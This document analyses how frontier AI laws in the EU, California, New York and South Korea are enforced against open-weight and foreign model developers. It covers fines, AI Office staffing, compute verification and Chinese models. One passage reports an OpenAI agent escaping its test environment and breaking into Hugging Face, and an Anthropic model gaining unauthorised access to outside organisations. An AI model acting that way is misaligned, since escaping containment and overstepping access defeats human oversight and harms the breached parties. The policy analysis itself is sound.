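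New York has a daily penalty, but it applies only to the disclosure statement, a form listing a large developer's addresses, owners and contacts. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a developer that fails to file the statement, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 over a full year, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company in this tier. The regulator can also collect the developer's unpaid share of the regulator's running costs, so a company saves nothing by refusing to register. The daily penalty does not apply to a missing safety framework or an unreported incident.

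The law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It doesn't specify who must operate the model, so it might cover a foreign open-weight developer if a New Yorker runs a copy at home. However, companies that only host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so a cloud company could offer a downloaded model without taking on these duties. The law exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

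According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and both state laws are likely targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, divides the act's rules into transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a single system can fall under both the safety and the high-impact rules.

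Article 32 requires developers of frontier models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. In January the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok-3 was above Korea's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so either the government estimated the model's compute differently or the model did not meet the other criteria.

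The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). That is roughly 0.004% of $500 million in revenue. Chambers, a legal publisher, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that AI is being used, failing to appoint a local representative when the act requires one, and disobeying a corrective order. Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection.

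According to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, failing to give advance notice can lead directly to a fine, while failing to label AI-generated content leads to a corrective order. Neglecting the frontier safety duties is not a direct ground for a fine either, so a developer that did so would apparently receive an order first and risk a fine only by disobeying it. Asia News Network reports that the government can impose fines only if a company ignores a corrective order, which omits the direct fine for failing to give advance notice.

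Even these fines are mostly on hold. According to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, the Korean government will generally defer both investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year, except after serious social harm such as a loss of life. A critical IAPP article quotes official documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium."

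The act does not appear to treat open weights differently. Its duty to notify users probably affects companies that run a service more than developers that only upload weights. Cooley notes that the government can also suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension could cost the provider of a hosted model far more than the fine, but it would not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

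Korea's rules may become stricter. An amendment that took effect on 21 July dealt with public procurement and support for vulnerable groups, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). It does not appear to have changed the fines. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine further amendment bills in about six weeks. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. All nine were pending in early August.

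### What compliance costs

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of what a general-purpose model developer spends to comply with any of these laws. The European Commission estimated compliance costs for its original 2021 proposal, but that proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The estimates covered high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which are subject to different duties, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model or documenting its training data.

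The relevant cost of compliance is the spending a law adds, which is harder to measure than total spending. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that already tests its models and describes the results might need only some legal review to comply. A newcomer would have to hire people and write its procedures from scratch, so the same law could cost it more despite its smaller size.

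Complying with similar laws together should also cost developers less than complying with each separately. Bommasani and colleagues say harmonising rules across jurisdictions is critical to reducing the burden on developers. Under New York's amendments, for example, a company can use much the same framework and transparency report in both states, but has to organise its incident reporting around New York's 72-hour deadline.

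Suppose a developer employs five compliance specialists at a total cost of €1 million a year. That would be 0.001% of turnover for the €100 billion technology group and 2% for the €50 million start-up. If the work took fifty people at the same cost per person, the shares would rise to 0.01% and 20%. Claims that the rules are ruinous or trivial for small developers are mostly guesswork without better evidence of how many staff compliance requires.

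Staff may not be the largest expense for an open-weight developer. Testing what hostile users could do with the weights is expensive and can delay the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index. An extra month of testing would have lengthened that gap by about a third, and a rival might have published a comparable model in the meantime. Compliance budgets don't record this kind of delay, so a survey of them would miss it.

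## How regulators detect a breach and what enforcement costs

The European Commission can demand a developer's records, inspect its weights and source code, and order it to keep a model off the market. So far it has publicly used only its mildest power, the request for information. About 40 people in the AI Office work on the safety of the most advanced models, which is enough to investigate only a few developers thoroughly each year. Published weights save investigators some work, but investigators can learn little from them about how much compute went into training.

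### How a case reaches the AI Office

The AI Office normally learns of a systemic-risk model from the developer's own notification. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights without notifying anyone because it puts the training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. One of its employees knows the true total was 1.5 × 10^25, so the developer's figure is off by more than the permitted 30%.

Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of model providers are among those who can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, anonymously if they wish (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

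Companies that build products on the model can complain too. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. Anyone who builds an AI system on downloaded weights could qualify, so a popular open-weight model may have thousands of potential complainants. But few would know much about how the model was trained, especially if the developer was exempt from giving them documentation.

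Independent researchers have no equally direct channel. The general complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) covers AI systems, not the models they are built on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, suggests a member of the public might complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers. It acknowledges this reading is untested. Researchers could also take their findings to the scientific panel. If a majority of its 60 members back a qualified alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

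Of all these people, only the employee is likely to know how much compute the developer used.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office would probably start by asking for the developer's compute records. Under *Article 91*, as published on the European Commission's website, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If a developer ignores the request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

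If the developer's answer doesn't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives a second reason for an evaluation, to investigate systemic risks, but only for models in the upper tier. This developer disputes that its model belongs in that tier, so the AI Office would be safer citing the gaps in the developer's answer.

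The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand extensive access to a model, including its source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. If the model is open-weight, evaluators can get much of this access by downloading it.

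The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent but cannot veto the appointment. These checks are sensible but may leave few candidates. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) already describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as very small.

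After that, the Commission can request that the developer comply with the documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can request risk mitigation only if a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Informal tests on downloaded weights could therefore start a case but could not replace that evaluation. The developer of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

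In urgent cases, Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This may be its most valuable power over open-weight models, because it could stop a release that nobody can reverse. But the Commission has to know about the model before its release, and the developer in this example told it nothing. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, so a developer could also challenge the power by arguing that the Commission gave itself one that the Act does not contain.

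Before any fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts can read the rest of the file. The developer can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine, and this period can also restart. The regulation also mentions periodic penalty payments in these rules on time limits, but it can't create a penalty that the Act doesn't authorise.

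Neither the regulation nor Articles 91 to 93 set a deadline for finishing an investigation. A case that took two years could end long after most users had moved on to a newer model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes that the Office called them "simple" requests, though they were less simple than the name suggested. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer could answer the last question only for copies it hosts itself.

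The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. A missing summary is probably the easiest breach to detect, because anyone can look for the document. Publishing the summary is also one of the few duties that exempt open-source developers still have.

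Later requests concerned two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

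Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against a model provider under the Act, or fined one, by early December.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose one. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph points out that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

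OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, so the incidents are a poor test of whether the AI Office can detect problems. Both companies were running their own models at the time. If someone else had been running a downloaded model, its developer might not have known about the attack.

The cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the research exemption puts it outside the Act's scope. The Commission could respond that the systemic-risk duties cover risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have less power over what happens before release, the period that matters most for open-weight models.

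### Enforcement in the United States

So far, no American enforcement action has clearly been based on a frontier-model law. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, and the federal order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June was based on export controls.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). This sounds more like a general claim of unsafe conduct than a claim under SB 53, which doesn't specify how good a developer's safeguards must be. It is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53 at all.

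SB 53 could still help the state's lawyers by giving them a published framework to compare with the company's conduct. The law caps its main penalty at $1 million per violation, so in a serious case they would have good reason to look for other legal grounds as well.

### What a regulator can learn from the weights

The AI Office can check some facts about an open-weight model without the developer's help or knowledge.

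| Question | Can the AI Office tell from the release? |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Yes, by testing it, including after hostile fine-tuning |
| How large is it, and what is its architecture? | Yes |
| Does it qualify as open source under the Act? | Mostly, from the licence, price and public documentation |
| What data did the developer train it on? | Only in fragments |
| How much compute did training take? | Only a rough estimate |
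| What risks did the developer test for? | No, unless it published the results |

Openness helps regulators most with capability testing. The developer of a closed model can see which account is sending the test questions, unless the Commission makes it switch off the logs. With downloaded weights, the AI Office can run tests on its own computers and repeat them when methods improve. It still needs enough chips and skilled staff, which are expensive for a model with trillions of parameters.

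Training data is much harder to check. If a model reproduces a long passage from a novel, the novel was probably in its training data, but a model may also have been trained on a novel it can't reproduce. A regulator can therefore sometimes show that a developer's data summary left something out, but can't confirm that the summary is complete.

The AI Office cannot tell from a model's weights what internal risk work the developer did. A developer that spent months testing for dangerous capabilities could publish the same file as one that did no tests. If the AI Office finds that a model is dangerous, this may suggest that the developer's assessment was poor, but the AI Office needs the developer's records or a witness to prove it.

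### Verifying a compute figure

Compute figures are self-reported because the final weights contain no count of the operations that produced them. If the model in the earlier example uses 100 billion parameters for each token, then at six operations per parameter per token, the developer's figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 15 trillion training tokens. The employee's figure of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 25 trillion, but the file would be the same size in both cases.

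Benchmark scores can't reliably distinguish the two totals either, because the totals differ by a factor of about 1.7, while Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission's rules also count compute that leaves even less evidence, such as compute used to generate samples that the developer then discarded.

An independent check would have to start with the hardware. The Commission's example assumes that chips run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about three weeks to perform 9 × 10^24 operations and about five weeks to perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra two weeks should show up in cloud bills, electricity records and the logs of the software that assigns work to the chips.

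An auditor could compare these records with one another and with the developer's training logs. The auditor could test the logs by rerunning the training between two saved copies of the model and checking whether the result closely matched the later copy. A close match would be good evidence that the recorded training happened, but it would not rule out training that the developer left out of the logs. To rule that out, the auditor would need to account for all the chips the developer owned or rented.

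The Commission's powers only partly fit this work. The regulation's examples of access include the infrastructure that hosts a model, but the developer may have trained the model elsewhere. The Commission could ask for more, since the examples are not exhaustive. But Article 91 lets it send requests to the model's provider and doesn't mention the cloud company that rented out the chips. The Commission would depend mainly on the developer's own copies of bills and logs, which may be harder to obtain if the developer has no EU presence.

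Random audits of compute would be expensive, and most would concern models obviously above or below the threshold. It would be better to require developers near the threshold to keep their bills, logs and some saved copies of the model, which regulators would examine only if a tip or a surprisingly strong benchmark result gave them reason to. This would be a new duty for exempt open-source developers.

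### How many cases the AI Office can handle

Published figures for the AI Office's safety staff range from 36 to more than 40. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the figure as 36. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted an official who said that 38 of the office's 145 staff were in the safety team and 34 were in the regulation and compliance team. An earlier parliamentary reply by Virkkunen put the safety unit at more than 40, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

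More staff should arrive in 2027. McNeil wrote in July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares explains that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, about 40 posts should become available during 2027, split between the two teams.

Critics think this is too few. Christoph cites a report by the civil society group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Money may not be enough to reach that number, since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described difficulty filling posts. The Commission can supplement its staff with the scientific panel and outside experts, but AI Office staff still have to manage their work and turn the results into a case that would survive an appeal.

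A simple calculation shows how staffing limits detection:

chance of investigation per year = (staff × share of time on cases) ÷ (person-years per case × number of models)

The Commission has not published the cost of a case, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose 40 AI Office staff spend half their time on investigations and a full case takes four person-years. The office can then complete five cases a year. If it chooses at random among 50 models, each has a 10% chance of a full investigation in a given year. Suppose also that an investigation finds and proves an existing breach 60% of the time.

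| Staff | Models | Full cases per year | Chance of investigation | Chance of proving an existing breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 40 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 80 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 12% |
| 80 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 6% |

If the number of models doubles, the AI Office needs twice the staff to keep the same chance of detection. The chance of proving a given breach rises from 6% in one year to about 27% over five years, if the AI Office keeps choosing models at random and the number of models stays the same.

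The AI Office can choose which developers to investigate better than chance by following tips and sending requests that take little effort before it commits to a full case. The copyright requests reached more than 30 companies at once, and a developer that answers badly becomes a candidate for investigation. This works well for detecting missing documents but less well for detecting a false compute figure, which can look normal on paper.

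Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should focus its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. In the example with 40 staff and 50 models, focusing on the top ten models would raise their chance of investigation to 50% a year and reduce the chance for the rest to zero. That is probably the best use of such a small team if the aim is to prevent the worst harms. But most leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, so many of them could fall outside the top ten, even though the AI Office is less likely to be able to correct a mistake after they are released.

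Enforcement costs little compared with the possible fines. At an assumed €150,000 per person-year, a four-person-year case costs €600,000 in staff time, or 4% of a €15 million fine. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and developers can affect how much of their time a case takes. If a large company disputes every request and doubles the work to eight person-years, the case takes up the staff time for two of the AI Office's five annual cases. The 50-page limit on replies should help contain the extra work, though it doesn't apply to annexes of evidence.

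## Enforcement after weights are released and against developers abroad

Once people have downloaded a model, the European Commission can still fine its developer and stop further distribution by that developer, but it can't get the copies back. Its powers over general-purpose models apply only to providers, so they are weakest against a company with no office or assets in the EU. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies, and some may have neither. American lawmakers have proposed restricting who can use Chinese models, and China has proposed controls on exporting them.

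### What each remedy does to existing copies

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching more customers. Recalling it means getting customers to return it or stop using it, or disabling it remotely. The European Commission's text of Article 93 applies both words to models. The table below assumes they mean much the same for models.

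| Remedy | What the developer must do | Effect on copies that others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Pay | None |
| Corrective measure | Supply the missing documents or copyright policy | None, though users may learn more about the model |
| Risk mitigation | Add safeguards or publish a safer version | None, unless users install the new version |
| Restriction | Limit who can get the model | None |
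| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model in the EU | None, and new users may find it elsewhere |
| Recall | Try to get users to delete or disable their copies | Depends on the users |

The developer of a closed model can recall it by switching it off. An open-weight developer usually doesn't know who has its model, and may have no legal right to make them stop using it. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, is perpetual and irrevocable for users who follow its terms. The kind of licence that qualifies a model for an exemption under the Act therefore makes a recall harder.

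An open-weight developer could respond to a recall request by deleting its official download, warning users and publishing a corrected version. If people still kept using the old copies, the Commission would struggle to justify fining the developer, because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures.

Under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. Either could easily happen with an open-weight model, since other people can keep modifying it. But reopening the case only gives the Commission the same remedies against the same developer.

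### Hosting platforms

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a repository such as Hugging Face remains the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't become responsible for the model by hosting it. Under Article 93, the Commission has to ask the developer to take the model down and can't order Hugging Face to remove it.

If the developer refuses, a regulator might be able to use the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. The Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information connected with an activity that breaches EU law, so a regulator could argue that it covers a model whose developer has ignored its safety duties. This argument seems to be untested, and it would be weaker if the developer had only failed to publish a training summary, because the weights themselves might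 be legal.

A platform can also remove a model voluntarily, which would interrupt software that downloads the weights automatically during installation. But others can upload the model to a platform outside the EU or share it directly. Meta gave only approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks about a week later, as The Verge reported that March.

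Modified copies of a model are harder to find than exact ones. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the checksum. Someone can also rename a modified copy and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

Cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are a more promising target. They control access to their own copies, and many have offices in the EU. If a few large ones replaced a dangerous version with a safer one, they could protect many users. But they don't become providers just by hosting a model that is already on the EU market, so the Commission would have to rely on persuasion or another law.

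### A developer with no EU office

Suppose a laboratory outside the EU has worldwide turnover of €40 million, including €200,000 a year from EU customers. It publishes a model under an open licence but ignores the duty to publish a training summary. Its maximum fine is the fixed amount of €15 million, because that is higher than three per cent of its turnover, which is €1.2 million. The actual fine would probably be much smaller.

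Even a €1 million fine would equal five years of the laboratory's EU revenue. If it had no assets in the EU, it would lose less by refusing to pay and giving up its European customers. Alibaba has more to lose because it has a cloud business in Europe, and its worldwide turnover would make the maximum fine much larger.

Under the EU's founding treaties, the Commission can enforce its fines through the national courts of member states. It could therefore try to seize a developer's European bank accounts or money that European customers owe the developer. Courts outside the EU generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. An unpaid fine could still deter customers and investors, and the Commission could try to collect it if the developer opened a European office before the time limit for collection expired.

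The Commission may also have trouble getting information. Article 54 normally requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to believe the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information showed that it expected providers to have appointed a representative.

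An exempt open-source developer doesn't need a representative, so there may be nobody in the EU who holds its records or is authorized to speak for it. This saves small laboratories money, but it leaves the AI Office without a contact for the developers over which it has the least influence. A representative wouldn't solve the problem of collecting a fine, because Article 101 applies to the provider itself.

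### When an EU company becomes responsible

A company that builds a product on someone else's model is normally responsible for the product but not for the model. Under the guidelines, the company is also responsible for the model if the model's developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU.

| How the model reaches the EU | Who is the model's provider |
|---|---|
| The developer uploads it for anyone to download, including people in the EU | The developer |
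| The developer supplies it outside the EU, and another company puts it in a product sold in the EU | The developer |
| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU | The company that builds the product |
| Someone modifies it with more than a third of the original training compute | The modifier, for the modified version |

A company that becomes a provider through an exclusion may be unable to fulfil its new duties. It has to summarise training data that it may never have seen. It probably can't claim the open-source exemption, because the guidelines don't allow a licence to discriminate by country. Unless the developer cooperates, the company's safest choice may be to use a different model.

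The exception also has a perverse result. If a foreign developer excludes the EU, responsibility passes to a company that the Commission may be able to act against. If the developer instead offers the model to Europeans and ignores the law, responsibility stays with the developer, which the Commission may be unable to act against.

For some other products, EU law deals with the difficulty of enforcing rules against companies abroad by giving duties to importers. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models. The EU could require companies that sell products built on a systemic-risk model to check that the model's developer has notified the Commission. This would be a modest burden for a company like Siemens, but small companies might avoid foreign open-weight models altogether.

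According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, national authorities can already prohibit, withdraw or recall a high-risk AI system if its provider doesn't fix problems such as missing documentation. Recalling such a product is more realistic than recalling released weights because the seller often knows its customers and may run the product itself.

But these powers will be of limited use for some time. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026), the main rules for standalone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points for market surveillance. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI already applies to chatbots, including those built on exempt open-source models.

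### Licences that exclude the EU

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withholds the rights to its multimodal models (those that process images as well as text) from people who live in the EU and companies based there. The policy doesn't restrict the text-only models, and it lets Europeans use products that contain the multimodal ones. Meta later included a similar restriction with Llama 4.

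Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta was concerned about training on Europeans' data under EU privacy law, rather than about the AI Act. This is good evidence that regulation can make a developer leave a market, but poor evidence that the AI Act's thresholds or fines did so.

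Meta would probably remain the provider despite its restriction. Under the guidelines, a developer can transfer responsibility only if it excludes the model's integration into products intended for the EU, but Meta expressly allows people in the EU to use such products. An American company could build an image-reading product on Llama 3.2 and sell it in Germany with Meta's permission.

Tencent's licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo, published in December 2024, is stricter. It doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its output there. This comes much closer to what the guidelines require.

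Leaving the EU market is easier for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. A closed developer has to block European customers and lose their payments, while an open-weight developer can exclude European users by adding a paragraph to its licence and may lose little direct income. Law-abiding European companies then lose access to the model, but anyone willing to ignore the licence can still get a copy, and regulators have more reason to worry about those users if the model is dangerous.

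### Chinese developers in Europe and the United States

Chinese open-weight models are popular in both markets. Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026) reports a US congressional advisory body's finding that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were more popular worldwide than those from OpenAI and Anthropic, though downloads are only a rough measure of use.

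Cost is a major reason for this. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that Lindy's costs for running models fell by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026) cites an October Politico report that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models.

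Open-weight models also give companies more control. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, European companies saw that a foreign government could cut off their access overnight. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers, which is an advantage for these customers even though it makes recall difficult for regulators.

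The AI Act imposes the same duties on Chinese developers as on any others. However, some newer Chinese models may not qualify for the open-source exemption because of their licences. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party note in a joint report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Like Meta's Llama licences, these would probably fail the EU's conditions for the exemption, so the developers would have to keep technical documentation and appoint an EU representative.

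Some evidence suggests poor compliance, but it is hard to interpret. EuroProspects, a European policy site, reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. The Act's definition of open source doesn't require developers to disclose training data, although EuroProspects treats the missing information as a violation of it. The omission could breach the separate duty to publish a training summary, but developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The figures also predate enforcement, so they can't show how developers have responded to the threat of fines.

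Chinese companies have mostly not signed the EU's voluntary codes. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But TechInformed, a technology news site, found no Chinese companies on a list of more than 25 signatories. About 190 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but none of the main Chinese model developers has.

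Developers can legally refuse to sign the general-purpose code, and Meta also rejected it. Huxiu's commentary suggests Chinese developers fear that committing to the European market could provoke restrictions from Beijing. This is plausible but speculative. A company that expects little EU enforcement would, like any other, also have reason to avoid extra paperwork.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has formally contacted any Chinese developer. Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies received the August requests. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients of the security requests. Chinese companies could be among those asked about copyright.

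The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access, its spokesperson told Politico. The study also covers American and European models and looks at capabilities, limitations and risks, though another official said that safety and security were not its main focus. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separately testing a couple of Chinese models. The results could help the AI Office decide which developers to question.

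### Restricting users and exports

The House report came out in November 2026 after a seven-month investigation by the two committees. Their chairmen obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. They propose building up American alternatives and barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

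These rules would work through American customers, so the government wouldn't have to collect a fine in China or prove how much compute a developer used. A contractor that wanted to keep its government work would have a strong reason to comply, but it would first have to find out which models its software contained, including those from its suppliers. The report's recommendations address this problem in a section called "Know What Is Running".

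The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than the equipment and can take months to replace. Models are certainly harder to trace, but the chairmen may exaggerate how hard it is to switch, since Lindy moved completely from Claude to DeepSeek.

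Restrictions on customers also do little to prevent deliberate misuse. The House report describes breaches at South Korean banks in September and October in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for federal contractors would not have stopped that attacker. A ban based on nationality also would not encourage Chinese developers to disclose more, since a company that documented and tested its model thoroughly would face the same ban as one that didn't.

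China's government can act earlier because it has authority over the developers. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes giving foreigners access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

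Export controls can't do much about weights that are already public, and the draft, like the US rule of January 2025, reflects this. But the draft doesn't automatically exempt future open releases, so officials could be able to stop a model before anyone downloads it. How often they would do so is uncertain. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

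Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing exports of the models. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping proposed a Chinese-led community for open-source AI at the September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Refusing many export licences would undermine that offer.

Under the draft, if Beijing refused to let a company publish a model's weights, the company could still sell API access to the model. European customers would lose the independence that made Chinese models attractive, but the AI Office would be dealing with a model that its developer could withdraw.

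## When a developer does better by paying than by complying

A developer that cares only about profit will break a rule when the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of compliance. Qiu and colleagues apply this reasoning to openness and find that a penalty large enough to make one developer open its model may have no effect on a developer with a stronger model. But their analysis leaves out several features of the AI Act, most importantly that developers of systemic-risk models get no exemption for opening them.

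### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. If an offence brings in Y and the authorities impose a punishment F with probability q, the offender expects:

expected utility = q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

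U converts money into satisfaction, which allows for people who dislike risk or enjoy it. A risk-neutral developer treats a 10% chance of losing €10 million as a certain loss of €1 million. For that developer the comparison is simpler:

comply if q × F > K

K is the compliance cost that the developer would save by breaking the rule, including any revenue it would lose by complying.

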